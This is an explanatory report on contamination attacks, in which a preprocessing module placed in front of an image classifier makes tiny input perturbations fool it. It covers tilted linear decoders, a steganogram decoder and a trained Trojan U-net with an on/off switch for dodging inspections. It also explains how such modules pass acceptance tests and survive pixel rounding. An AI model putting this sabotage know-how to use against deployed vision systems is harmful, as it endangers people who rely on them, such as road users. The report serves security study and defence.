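# Contamination attacks: how a module placed in front of an AI system passes on its adversarial weakness

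## What a contamination attack is

A contamination attack makes a working AI system vulnerable by placing another component in front of it. The component processes each input and passes the result to the system. It changes almost nothing that matters in ordinary inputs, so the system still answers them correctly. But when an attacker has altered an input too slightly for a person to notice, the component turns that small alteration into a large one, and the system gives a wrong answer. The attacker doesn't need to modify the original system, which may have been hard to fool before the component was added. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) proposed and named the attack in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*.

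### A camera, a processor and a classifier

In a car's vision system, the camera's sensor produces RAW data, a grid of noisy brightness readings that is not yet a colour picture. An image signal processor fills in the colours, removes noise, sharpens edges and adjusts tones. A classifier, a neural network trained on labelled pictures, then assigns the finished picture a label, such as "stop sign".

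*All You Need is RAW* (2021) describes the processor in the middle as a sequence of modules. In hardware, these are proprietary units whose behaviour the user does not know. Some researchers have replaced the whole sequence with a neural network, for instance to brighten pictures taken in poor light. Every image-capturing pipeline contains such processing, but *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found little security research on it compared with the other layers of the system.

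The module, G, is the component that comes first, and the downstream system, F, receives its output. For an input x, here the sensor's readings, the module produces the picture G(x). The downstream system then produces F(G(x)), a score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score wins. Together, the two form the composed system, F∘G. F receives only G(x), never x itself, so testing F on pictures doesn't show whether F∘G behaves as well.

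### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The change is written δ, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size it may have. A norm measures this size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change across all pixels.

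In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely and can compute its gradients, which measure how each pixel affects each score. The standard procedure starts from the original image, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that favours the wrong label, trims the total change to fit the budget, and repeats. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and has to rely on its outputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) concede that the white-box assumption is very strong, but justify it as a test against the worst case.

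A classifier's clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and its robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs attacked within a stated budget. *VanillaBench* (2026) explains that the public leaderboard RobustBench records both, measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. RobustBench's usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger images.

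The main way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues note that it usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. One strong CIFAR-10 entry in the leaderboard snapshot that *Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces has a clean accuracy of 88.74% and a robust accuracy of 66.10%. So a "robust" classifier is one that usually withstands changes up to a stated size. A contamination attack exploits the fact that this size is measured at the classifier's own input.

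### Why a robust classifier does not protect the pipeline

Suppose the input changes from x to x + δ. If δ is small and both parts are smooth, the change in the final scores is approximately

F(G(x + δ)) − F(G(x)) ≈ J_F J_G δ

Here J_G is the matrix of partial derivatives of the module at x. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the module's output i changes as its input j changes. J_F is the corresponding matrix for the downstream system, taken at G(x). The matrices apply from right to left, so the module first turns δ into J_G δ, and the downstream system then responds to that change.

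Adversarial training of F keeps its response small when its input, G(x), changes slightly, but it does not affect J_G. The attacker's ε limits the change to x, not the resulting change to G(x). If the module turns a tiny δ into a large J_G δ, the classifier receives a picture outside the range in which it was tested.

A toy case with two numbers instead of thousands of pixels makes this concrete. Let F look only at the first number and answer "yes" if it is positive. For the input (1, 0), an attacker who works on F directly must lower the first number by more than 1. Now put a module in front that computes

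G(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + 100x₂, x₂)

and suppose that in all ordinary data the second number is zero. The module then returns every ordinary input unchanged, and no test on ordinary data can tell it from a module that does nothing. But the change δ = (0, −0.011) sends (1, 0) to (−0.1, −0.011), and the answer flips to "no". The attacker now needs about a hundredth of the earlier change, although F is exactly what it was.

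Stretching alone would not have been enough. A module that computes (x₁, 100x₂) stretches the second number just as strongly, and F never responds, because it ignores that number. What counts is the product J_F J_G: the module has to stretch δ into a direction to which the downstream system is sensitive. (The largest factor by which a module can stretch any distance, its Lipschitz constant, is a cruder quantity, though it comes into its own when someone wants a guarantee.)

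The formula is only a guide to small changes, and a strong enough module can make much larger ones. For example, a module could turn a slightly altered photograph of a cat into a clear photograph of a truck. A perfect classifier would then answer "truck", which is correct for the picture it received but wrong for the one that entered the pipeline. More adversarial training of F on its own cannot fix this, because F would have to stop recognizing clear photographs of trucks, which would make it a worse classifier.

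A module can also weaken an attack. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes an attacker who can alter the output of the preprocessing module from one who can only alter its input, for example through a compromised camera. Against the second kind of attacker, a simple low-pass filter, which smooths out fine detail, could weaken several standard white-box attacks. In the terms above, J_G δ was smaller than δ or pointed in a harmless direction. The paper's lesson for attackers is to account for the filter when computing the perturbation.

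In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) tested how much can depend on an ordinary module by keeping the classifier fixed and varying the image processor. They looked for a change to the RAW data that would make one camera pipeline give a chosen wrong label while pipelines with other processors kept their original answers. The search minimised the sum of a penalty for failing to produce the wrong label in the target pipeline and a penalty for each other pipeline whose scores changed.

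The processors were commercial automotive hardware, and the researchers could not compute gradients through them, so they trained a neural network to imitate each one and used its gradients instead. The first imitations produced images that looked right but gradients that were often useless for the attack. Retraining them on perturbed versions of the images under attack solved the problem. The attack then fooled the pipeline it targeted 92% of the time, so keeping the processor's workings secret evidently gave little protection.

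The pipelines shared a classifier, so the difference between them must come from the processor. Phan and colleagues conclude that these processors can destroy, introduce or amplify adversarial patterns, whereas earlier work had assumed that they preserve them. The result is evidence that G can determine whether an attack works. This is a weaker claim than Tanay and colleagues make, because the experiment did not measure how much any processor enlarges a perturbation, and the classifier was not especially robust to begin with.

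### What the attacker wants

A module G designed for this attack must leave ordinary inputs usable, so that F(G(x)) stays correct and the customer's acceptance test shows nothing odd. It must also turn some tiny perturbation into a large change that F responds to. The linear layer that Tanay and colleagues built to decode hidden images turns a perturbation of size ε in a suitable direction into one of size εk, where the attacker chooses k.

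The toy module met both aims, which are compatible because ordinary data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. A module can behave well in that part and wildly just outside it, where a test set drawn from ordinary data has no inputs.

A module can be dangerous even if nobody sabotaged it. Nobody tampered with Phan and colleagues' camera processors. Similarly, *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) examined a filter meant to clean up adversarial images and found that its output contained more unwanted noise than the attacked images that went in. In such cases, an engineer acting in good faith puts a fragile module in front of a sound system, and an attacker only has to exploit it later. A saboteur must first get the bad module installed. Checking where a module came from may therefore catch a saboteur, but a module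 from a trustworthy source can still be fragile.

How much the attacker must know about F also varies. Choosing the δ that makes J_F J_G δ as harmful as possible requires both matrices or good estimates of them, and Phan and colleagues used the classifier's gradients. But an attacker who can make the module produce a chosen picture needs to know only G. If the attacker chooses a photograph of a truck, any competent classifier will label it a truck. Tanay and colleagues describe contaminated systems this way, with the attacker preparing an input that decodes to a specific target image and the downstream system responding to that image. A more accurate F makes this kind of attack more reliable.

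### Neighbouring attacks

Several better-known attacks also leave a system that passes its tests and then fails. Removing the module, or replacing it with a sound one, and trying the prepared input again can help distinguish them from a contamination attack. If the weakness came from the module, the weakness disappears. In the following cases, F fails even without the module.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular signal sets off. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted one in the weights of a street-sign classifier, which then mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they had a certain sticker on them. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. They had considered a more obvious design, in which a second network detects the signal and a merging layer overrules the first network, but rejected it because the customer usually specifies the architecture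 and the attacker cannot add parts. A contamination attack avoids this problem because the extra part is added as preprocessing. Gu and colleagues also distinguish their backdoors from ordinary adversarial examples, which they compare to bugs in models that nobody built maliciously. The same distinction applies to preprocessing modules, which can be sabotaged or merely fragile.

Data poisoning damages F during training. The attacker inserts or alters training examples, and the finished model carries the fault in its weights. Gu and colleagues planted their backdoor this way. A contamination attack needs no access to F's training, which may have ended years earlier. An attacker could still poison the training of G. Vassilev and colleagues include a similar category in their taxonomy, supply-chain model poisoning, which covers suppliers who deliver models or components containing malicious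 code, and they call protection against it a critical open problem.

Transfer attacks rely on the fact that adversarial examples often carry over between separately trained models. An attacker can train a substitute model, compute a white-box attack on it and submit the result to the real target. The substitute never becomes part of the target, and the attack works because the two models share a weakness. In a contamination attack, the module's output reaches the downstream system directly, so that system need not share the module's weakness.

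The name has other uses. Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019), in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, apply it to manipulated records that one party adds to jointly held training data. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, apply it to false premises placed in a chatbot's context. Both differ from the attack described here, which involves a vulnerable module in front of a working system.

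## A linear layer that decodes hidden images

The toy module relied on a number that is zero in all ordinary data. Photographs rarely have a pixel like that, but some combinations of their pixels hardly vary from one picture to the next. Tanay and colleagues call these flat directions. Tests on natural images barely measure how a model responds along them, so an attacker can make that response very strong without hurting the model's test results.

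### The proof for two classes

A two-class linear classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and answers according to the sign of the total. Write w for the list of weights and w·x for the total. Suppose that the images average to zero (subtracting the mean image ensures this) and that some direction u, of length one, satisfies u·x = 0 for every natural image x. The attacker chooses a number k, the tilting factor, and replaces the weights with

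w′ = w + k u

The new total is w·x + k(u·x). The second term is zero for every natural image, so the two classifiers agree on all of them, however large k is.

Now take the image

x̃ = x − 2 (w′·x) w′ / ‖w′‖²

which is the reflection of x in the boundary between the two classes. Its total is −(w′·x), so the answer flips. The distance between x and x̃ is 2|w·x| / ‖w′‖. The numerator does not depend on k, but the denominator grows without limit as k grows, so the distance tends to zero. For example, let w have length 1 and be perpendicular to u. An image with a total of 1 is then 2 away from its reflection when k = 0, and 0.02 away when k = 100.

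The natural images lie in a sheet perpendicular to u. The boundary still crosses the sheet in the same place, but it leans over (hence the name "tilting") until it is almost parallel to the sheet. Every natural image then has the boundary close above or below it.

Tanay and colleagues tried this on the 3s and 7s of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using the flattest direction in the training images as u. The error rate was 2.0% for all five values of k they tried between 0 and 100, but the perturbation needed to turn a 3 into a 7 kept shrinking.

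They also built a version for a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers. In MNIST the top left pixel is always black. One extra unit in each hidden layer carries that pixel's value, p, to the output, where it adds kp to the score for the digit 0. Real digits have p = 0, so their scores don't change. But if another digit's score is higher than the score for 0 by M, any p above M/k makes the network classify the image as 0. This version needs a pixel with the same value in every image, which most datasets lack, and it changes the network's architecture.

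### Tilting a layer of a trained network

Principal component analysis removes the need for a dead pixel. It rotates the coordinate axes so that the first new axis points along the direction in which the data vary most, the second along the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. The last axes are the flat directions. Rotation preserves length, so a change of length 0.02 along a new axis is also a change of length 0.02 in pixel space.

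Consider a layer that multiplies an image by a matrix W to produce a list of features. The attacker finds the principal axes of the training images and those of the features that the layer computes from them, and then rewrites W in these axes:

W* = P_fᵀ W P_e

The columns of P_e are the principal axes of the images, and the columns of P_f are those of the features. The entry of W* in row i and column j is how much feature component i changes when image component j increases by one.

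To tilt the layer, the attacker overwrites the entry in the first row and last column with k. A change of size ε along the flattest image direction now moves the main feature component by εk. The attacker can do the same for d pairs, connecting the second feature component to the second-flattest image direction and so on. Each factor is scaled to the natural spread of the feature component it controls. Rotating back gives a matrix of the original size, so the architecture stays the same.

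Tanay and colleagues tested this on a four-layer perceptron trained on Street View House Numbers, a dataset of photographed digits. Its first layer turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features. With d = 32 and k = 40, the attack overwrites 32 of the roughly 1.6 million entries of W*. Accuracy stayed at 92.0%. On 1,000 test images, the median ℓ2 length of a successful perturbation fell from 1.5 to 0.067, a factor of about 22. The original network was fairly hard to fool, since some of the images that fooled it looked like the wrong digit.

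This experiment puts the weakness inside the classifier, so the experiment is not yet a contamination attack. Moving the weakness into a separate module can also make tilting easier. Tilting works best on early layers, because small changes to an image tend not to reach the flat directions of later ones. But in modern image classifiers, the early layers usually process small patches, which have too few dimensions for much tilting. A linear layer that takes in the whole image avoids both problems, and the attacker can place it in front of any classifier.

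### The steganogram decoder

The simplest layer to tilt is the identity map, which returns its input unchanged. Tilting it produces the steganogram decoder, named after steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The decoder is sabotage, since the attacker chooses its large entries on purpose.

Let xᵢ now stand for the i-th principal component of an image with m dimensions, and σᵢ for the standard deviation of natural images along it. For i from 1 to d, the decoder computes

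G(x)ᵢ = xᵢ + Kᵢ xₘ₊₁₋ᵢ, where Kᵢ = k σᵢ / σ₁

and it leaves all other components alone. The flattest direction thus controls the component that matters most to the picture. In a natural image the flat component is close to zero, so the second term adds little.

To hide a target image t in an ordinary image x, the attacker replaces the flat components of x with

x̃ₘ₊₁₋ᵢ = (tᵢ − xᵢ) / Kᵢ

The decoder multiplies (tᵢ − xᵢ)/Kᵢ by Kᵢ and adds xᵢ, which gives exactly tᵢ. Suppose the first component of a cat photograph is 2 and the first component of the target, a truck, is −7. The decoder has to add −9 to the cat's component. With k = 450, the attacker sets the last component to −9/450 = −0.02, and the decoder returns 2 + 450 × (−0.02) = −7.

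Tanay and colleagues built the decoder for CIFAR-10, where m = 3,072, with k = 450 and up to 1,024 tilted directions. At the full 1,024, the first third of the output's components comes from the truck, the middle third still comes from the cat, and the last third holds the message. The truck dominates because the first components contain most of what makes pictures differ. In the examples that they print, an ordinary image passes through almost unchanged even at this setting, and with enough tilted directions a prepared image comes out looking just like the target. (An auditor who has the matrix can detect the tilting from its singular values, the factors by which it stretches different directions.)

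### What the downstream system receives

F receives something close to a photograph of a truck, so the attacker needs to know only the decoder. The same prepared image should therefore also work against any competent classifier with a truck class.

Making F more robust would probably help the attacker. The decoded picture differs from t because it still contains the cat's middle components and the message. These remnants act as a small perturbation of a truck photograph, and they are less likely to change the output of a robust F.

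This argument is plausible, but Tanay and colleagues did not test it. They describe the decoder as a stand-alone adversarial module that can pass on its vulnerability to any system placed behind it, and say this "opens up the possibility" of contamination attacks. They show decoded images but report no attack on a downstream classifier. A search of the preprint archive arXiv found no later paper reporting such a test, though one search cannot rule out that somebody has done it.

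The most important untested question may be how F∘G behaves on ordinary images. People see almost no change in the decoder's output, but classifiers often react to changes that people cannot see. A fragile F might therefore lose accuracy behind the decoder, and the customer's acceptance test would then reveal a problem. Measuring the clean accuracy of F∘G would settle this and would not be difficult.

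### How large k must be

Tanay and colleagues chose k by trial and error. In their tests, the street-number classifier stayed robust when d and k were small, and its accuracy on natural images began to drop when they were large. The following estimate is not in their paper, but it follows from their construction and explains both results.

Take one main component and the flat direction that controls it. Let Δ be the move that the attacker needs in the main component, and ε the largest change along the flat direction that nobody will notice. Let s be the natural spread along the flat direction, and η the largest disturbance of the main component that ordinary images can suffer without harm. The factor K for this pair must satisfy Kε ≥ Δ and Ks ≤ η, which together give

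Δ/ε ≤ K ≤ η/s

Such a K exists only if ε/s ≥ Δ/η, so if natural images vary too much along the flat direction, the attack fails whatever K the attacker chooses. In the worked example, Δ is 9 and ε is 0.02, so K must be at least 450. If the attacker can tolerate a disturbance of 0.5, natural images can vary by at most about 0.001 along the flat direction.

With many pairs, the small changes add up. The change for pair i has size (σ₁/k) × |tᵢ − xᵢ| / σᵢ. For two unrelated images the square of the last fraction averages 2, so the whole message has a length of about

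(σ₁/k) √(2d)

To hide more of the picture at the same visibility, the attacker has to raise k in proportion to the square root of d. If σ₁ is 7, a plausible value for CIFAR-10 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the message for 1,024 directions at k = 450 has a length of about 0.7. That is roughly 3 of the 255 grey levels per pixel value, as a root-mean-square average (like the other per-value figures below). At k = 45 it would be about 32 levels, which anyone could see.

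Rounding also sets an upper limit on k. Digital images store pixel values as whole numbers, which alone gives natural images a spread of about 0.001 along almost any direction. For ordinary images to keep their first component within a tenth of its natural spread, k cannot be much above 600. The limit is lower if the images also vary along the flat direction for other reasons. So k = 450 works, but the range of suitable values is not wide.

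### How common flat directions are

Several recent measurements suggest that natural images use very little of the space available to them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, computed the participation ratio, which counts the directions that contribute substantially to the variation in a dataset. If λᵢ is the variance along principal component i, the ratio is

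(λ₁ + … + λₘ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₘ²)

It equals m if all variances are the same, and 1 if the data vary in only one direction. For each class of CIFAR-10 it is about 10 out of 3,072. A second measure, which estimates dimension from the distances between nearest neighbours, gives about 20. Classes in ImageNet are roughly 20-dimensional in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

These figures seem encouraging for the attacker but aren't conclusive, because a linear decoder needs directions that are flat across the whole dataset. The participation ratio depends mostly on the largest variances, so it reveals little about how flat the last thousand directions are. The nearest-neighbour measure follows curved shapes, so it can be low even when no direction is flat. A circle, for example, has one dimension by this measure but varies in both directions of the plane.

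Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, come closer to what the decoder needs. They enclosed image datasets in boxes whose sides run along the principal components and measured how the volume changed with resolution. For a collection of vegetable seed photographs, their results imply that the typical side of the box (the geometric mean) shrank from 0.65 at 32 × 32 pixels to 0.10 at 96 × 96. The boxes for two other collections, one of food photographs and one of AI-generated pictures, also shrank. The researchers made many altered copies of each image to get enough data, so the exact volumes depend partly on the alterations. Still, the trend supports a prediction by Tanay and colleagues that the proportion of flat directions rises with resolution. This makes sense because neighbouring pixels in a sharp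 photograph are nearly equal and the differences between them hardly vary.

Even classifiers that nobody has tampered with seem to be more fragile when their inputs have more unused directions. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, study the gap between the number of dimensions an input has and the number the data actually use. They analyse two-layer networks trained to convergence on data that form well-separated clusters, and split each neuron's weights into a part along the data and a part perpendicular to them. On natural data, the perpendicular part only adds a constant and does no visible harm, but an attacker who moves an input off the data can use it to change the answer. The perpendicular part resembles the term k·u in the two-class proof, except that it arises by accident.

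The theorem by Haldar and colleagues bounds the size of a step that is enough to fool the network. As the gap grows, the bound on the largest change to any pixel value tends to zero, while the bound on the ℓ2 length falls and then levels off. The proof covers only small, idealised networks, so they also ran experiments. When they put a uniform grey border around MNIST digits, which adds dimensions but no information, smaller ℓ2 perturbations fooled the network.

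They then trained classifiers to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. The number of pixel values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while the nearest-neighbour estimate of the data's dimension rose only from 29 to 31. All the classifiers reached about 99% accuracy, but those for larger images were easier to fool. Part of this effect may come from the attack budget, which limited the change to each pixel value separately and so allowed a larger total change in a larger image.

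Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid that problem by measuring the mean squared change per pixel value. As resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the change needed for a 90% success rate fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20, depending on the dataset, even for the most robust model at each resolution. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the structure of the data or the design of the networks. Flat directions are therefore a good but unconfirmed candidate for the cause.

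A poisoning experiment by Tanay and colleagues shows more directly that modern networks can learn to respond to flat directions. They took a picture of an apple, kept only the components that account for the last 0.5% of the variation in CIFAR-10, and added this faint pattern to some training images, which they labelled with an extra class. They repeated this with five apples. When half the training images carried the pattern, the network reliably assigned images with the pattern to the extra class, and its accuracy on clean images averaged 94.9%, compared with 95.2% for a network trained without the pattern. The pattern still worked when only 0.1% of the training images carried it, but the effect dropped sharply at 0.01%.

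Flat directions also suggest a defence. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) cites earlier work by Bhagoji and colleagues, who forced attackers to make much larger changes by removing low-variance principal components from the input. Such a filter would delete the message hidden in a steganogram, but only if it came before the decoder. After decoding, the image of the truck would lie in the main components, so the filter would let it through.

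### What rounding does to the message

Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the formula for the steganogram produces fractions. Saving the steganogram as an image file therefore also acts as a crude filter.

In the worked example with a single tilted direction, the change of 0.02 is spread over 3,072 pixel values. If it is spread evenly, each value moves by about 0.09 of a grey level, so rounding to the nearest whole number restores the original cat exactly and erases the message. By the estimate above, the message for the full decoder with 1,024 directions changes each value by about 3 levels, which is enough to survive rounding. The decoder also amplifies the rounding errors, but at k = 450 they disturb each tilted component by only about 7% of its natural spread, so the decoded truck would be slightly noisy.

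The street-number attack falls between these cases. A perturbation of length 0.067 averages about 0.3 of a grey level per value, roughly the size of the rounding error. Tanay and colleagues don't report whether their adversarial examples still worked after being saved as ordinary image files, so the drop from 1.5 to 0.067 may overstate what an attacker could do with such a file.

Other attacks have run into the same problem. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, observed that rounding rarely matters when an attack changes pixel values by 10%, but that they could not ignore it for their own, much smaller perturbations. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains that efficient attacks stop just across the boundary between two classes, so rounding can push the image back. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*,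 tested 20 attack tools and found that rounding reduced the success of 14 of them, in the worst cases from 100% to about 10%. Rounding probably affects the 2026 results on resolution too. At 400 × 400 pixels, the perturbations that fooled one undefended network in 90% of cases averaged at most about 0.06 of a grey level per value, and saving the image would probably erase many of them.

But an attacker who expects rounding can work with whole numbers. In the single-direction example, they could change about 280 of the 3,072 values by one full level each, choosing the signs to match the flat direction. The total along that direction would again be 0.02, and a one-level change is invisible. Carlini and Wagner repair rounded adversarial examples similarly, by searching through changes to one pixel value at a time. Bu and colleagues designed an attack that searches only among whole-number images,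 and it succeeded almost every time.

An ordinary adversarial perturbation can survive even much coarser rounding. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reduces images to a few brightness levels with Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. With 20 levels, spaced about 13 grey values apart, the attacked classifiers assigned nearly as much confidence to the wrong answer as they did without the defence. Dithering preserves local averages, which may be why so much of the perturbation survived. Plain rounding to 256 levels, as in an image file, stops only attackers who have not planned for it.

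## A trained network that amplifies small perturbations

Tanay and colleagues built their decoder by hand and didn't test it in front of a classifier. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Amplification Trojan Network*, trained a small neural network to do a similar job and measured how several classifiers performed behind it. Their module is also sabotage, since it was trained to make the classifier fail.

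### What the module has to do

Let l be the correct label of an image x, and l* the wrong label that the attacker wants. A successful attack meets five conditions:

- label of F(x) = l
- label of F(G(x)) = l
- label of F(x + δ) = l
- label of F(G(x + δ)) = l*
- ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In words, the classifier works on ordinary images with or without the module in front. It labels the altered image correctly on its own, but mislabels it once the image has passed through the module. The alteration stays within the budget. The toy module at the start of the report meets all five conditions, because without G its F ignores the change to the second number.

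The third condition helps the attacker avoid detection, because an inspector who runs the altered image through the classifier alone sees a correct answer. Hu and colleagues also give the module an on/off switch, so the system can bypass it during an inspection.

### Training the module

The attacker starts with a finished classifier and never changes its weights. Training adjusts only G, by repeating two steps. The first holds G fixed and searches for a perturbation δ within the budget that makes F(G(x + δ)) favour a wrong label. This is an ordinary white-box attack on the composed system. The second holds δ fixed and adjusts G to reduce

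c ‖F(G(x)) − F(x)‖² + CE(F(G(x + δ)), l*)

The first term is the squared difference between the classifier's scores on a clean image with and without the module. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives l* a high probability. The constant c sets the balance between clean behaviour and attack strength. Hu and colleagues tried values up to 1,000 and chose 150 for the module trained with targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

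Adversarial training alternates between similar steps, but they work against each other. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write it as a minimum over the classifier's weights of a maximum over the perturbation δ, so the attack raises the loss and the training lowers it. When the attacker trains an amplifying module, both steps lower the attack term, and the perturbation and the module adapt to each other.

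Training the network requires gradients from the classifier or a similar one, but little data. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues used 5,000 of the more than one million available images, five from each of the 1,000 categories.

### A denoiser with the opposite purpose

The module's design comes from a defence that Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They trained a network to clean up adversarial images before they reached a fixed classifier. Two of them, Jun Zhu and Xiaolin Hu, later worked on the amplifying module. Both networks are variants of the U-net, which shrinks an image in stages and enlarges it again, with direct connections that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. The output is the same size as the input, so a U-net fits easily in front of a classifier.

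Liao and colleagues first trained their denoiser to restore the pixels of the clean image. It removed some of the adversarial noise, but what remained grew from layer to layer inside the classifier. Against perturbations of 4/255, accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%. They then trained the denoiser to restore the classifier's scores instead, and accuracy rose to 75.2%, close to the 76.7% that the classifier achieved on clean images without any filter. (They computed these attacks without taking the denoiser into account, so the figures say little about an attacker who knows it is there.)

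This better denoiser left more noise in the pixels than the attack had put there. It removed part of the perturbation, but it also added changes of its own that pushed the classifier's scores back towards the right answer. The amplifying module adds changes that push the scores towards a wrong answer. It has the same place in the pipeline and a similar architecture, and its loss also compares the classifier's scores. A customer who inspects only the architecture can't tell which of the two they have received. A trained network in this position wouldn't look unusual either, since *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) proposes a protective one for foundation models, the large pretrained models that users adapt to their own tasks.

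### Accuracy with and without the module

The table gives the main results of Hu and colleagues. In each cell, the first figure is for the classifier alone and the second is for the same classifier behind a module trained against it. Both attacks take ten steps. The untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while the targeted attack succeeds only if it gives one particular wrong label, chosen at random.

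| Classifier | Budget ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 95.00% → 94.28% | 49.89% → 3.31% | 17.94% → 86.52% |
| ResNet-18 with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 90.69% → 89.71% | 86.17% → 7.12% | 1.94% → 83.19% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training, ImageNet | 0.01 | 59.06% → 58.96% | 35.92% → 0.30% | 0.36% → 93.16% |

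For this module, the clean accuracies settle the question that Tanay and colleagues left open about their decoder. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the first module causes 72 additional errors, which an acceptance test could easily miss. The adversarially trained classifiers do no better under attack than the ordinary one, which supports the argument that robustness at the classifier's input doesn't protect the pipeline.

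Hu and colleagues call the effect amplification, but the module must do more than enlarge the perturbation. It seems to turn directions that are harmless to the classifier into harmful ones, as the steganogram decoder does. If it only multiplied δ by some factor, a perturbation that works through the module would point in a direction to which the classifier is already sensitive, and should do some damage without the module. When Hu and colleagues removed the module from in front of the ordinary ResNet-18, the same altered images did almost no damage, with accuracy at 95.12% and targeted success at 0.42%. Perturbations of the same size computed for the classifier alone had reduced accuracy to 72.96% and succeeded 17.94% of the time. The ten-step attack was not optimized to spare the bare classifier, because Hu and colleagues had set the term that would do so to zero. Whether the harmless directions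 are the flat ones described in the previous section is an open question.

The paper doesn't report how much the module enlarges the perturbation, although its printed examples show more noise in the output for attacked images than for clean ones. There is also indirect evidence from the adversarially trained ResNet-18, which withstands most changes of up to 0.004 on its own but is fooled by nearly all the attacked images when placed behind the module. Either the module produces changes larger than 0.004, or it alters images in ways to which the classifier is unusually vulnerable.

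Another measure of the effect is the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network. With the Carlini and Wagner attack, the average ℓ2 length needed to fool the ordinary ResNet-18 fell from 0.184 to about 0.05, roughly a quarter of its original value. For a small network on MNIST, it fell from 1.549 to between 0.014 and 0.043, depending on the module, a reduction of 36 to 112 times. The reduction may be larger on MNIST because many border pixels in its images are almost always black, which gives a module plenty of unused room.

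Rounding pixel values to whole grey levels might erase such small perturbations, since a perturbation of length 0.05 on CIFAR-10 changes each value by only about 0.23 of a level on average. The table's budget of 0.004 is more practical because it is just over 1/255, which lets an attacker change every value by one whole level. Hu and colleagues don't report a test on saved images.

The module also made the attack less reliable. With ten steps, targeted success on the ordinary ResNet-18 fell as the perturbation budget grew. A perfect attack would never do worse with a larger budget, because every perturbation allowed under a smaller budget is still allowed. Hu and colleagues found that the module makes the loss surface much more rugged, so the gradient changes quickly from point to point and large steps overshoot. With fifty smaller steps, success rose with the budget. The ten-step figures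 therefore understate how vulnerable the composed system is, and a tester who used a weak attack could overestimate its robustness.

### Moving the module to another classifier

An attacker may not know which classifier will end up behind the module. Hu and colleagues put modules trained against the ordinary ResNet-18 in front of three other CIFAR-10 classifiers: AlexNet, VGG9 and a small convolutional network. The table shows each classifier's accuracy without and with the module trained using targeted attacks.

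| Classifier | Clean images | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 91.02% → 90.06% | 62.66% → 0.89% | 26.36% → 22.71% |
| AlexNet | 90.56% → 89.98% | 85.98% → 28.83% | 71.91% → 56.73% |
| VGG9 | 92.43% → 91.70% | 83.95% → 7.70% | 62.37% → 49.40% |

The large drop for VGG9, from 83.95% to 7.70%, overstates the module's effect. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer would use whichever attack works best, which is the untargeted one against VGG9 alone and the targeted one when the module is in front. On this fairer comparison, accuracy falls from 62.37% to 7.70% for VGG9 and from 71.91% to 28.83% for AlexNet. The small network was already fragile without the module, at 26.36%.

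Oddly, the untargeted attack does much worse behind the module, even though it has the easier task. Training the module with untargeted attacks didn't help, as VGG9 still kept 57.17% of its accuracy. Hu and colleagues again attribute this to the rugged loss surface. Any wrong label found by the targeted attack also meets the untargeted attack's goal, so the high figures in the last column reflect a failure of the untargeted attack and don't show that the system is robust.

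Hu and colleagues reused the module with other classifiers, but they computed new perturbations for each pair of module and classifier, using gradients that ran back through both. The phrase "transfers to other classifiers" can mislead here, because they didn't test images prepared for the module and ResNet-18 on the module and VGG9. An attacker who wants to repeat their results on an unknown classifier therefore still needs its gradients, or good estimates of them, while an attacker with the steganogram decoder needs neither.

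Some of the prepared images would probably carry over anyway, as in other transfer attacks, especially since both systems would contain the same module. The experiment would be easy to run and would show how much danger the module poses to a customer who keeps the classifier secret.

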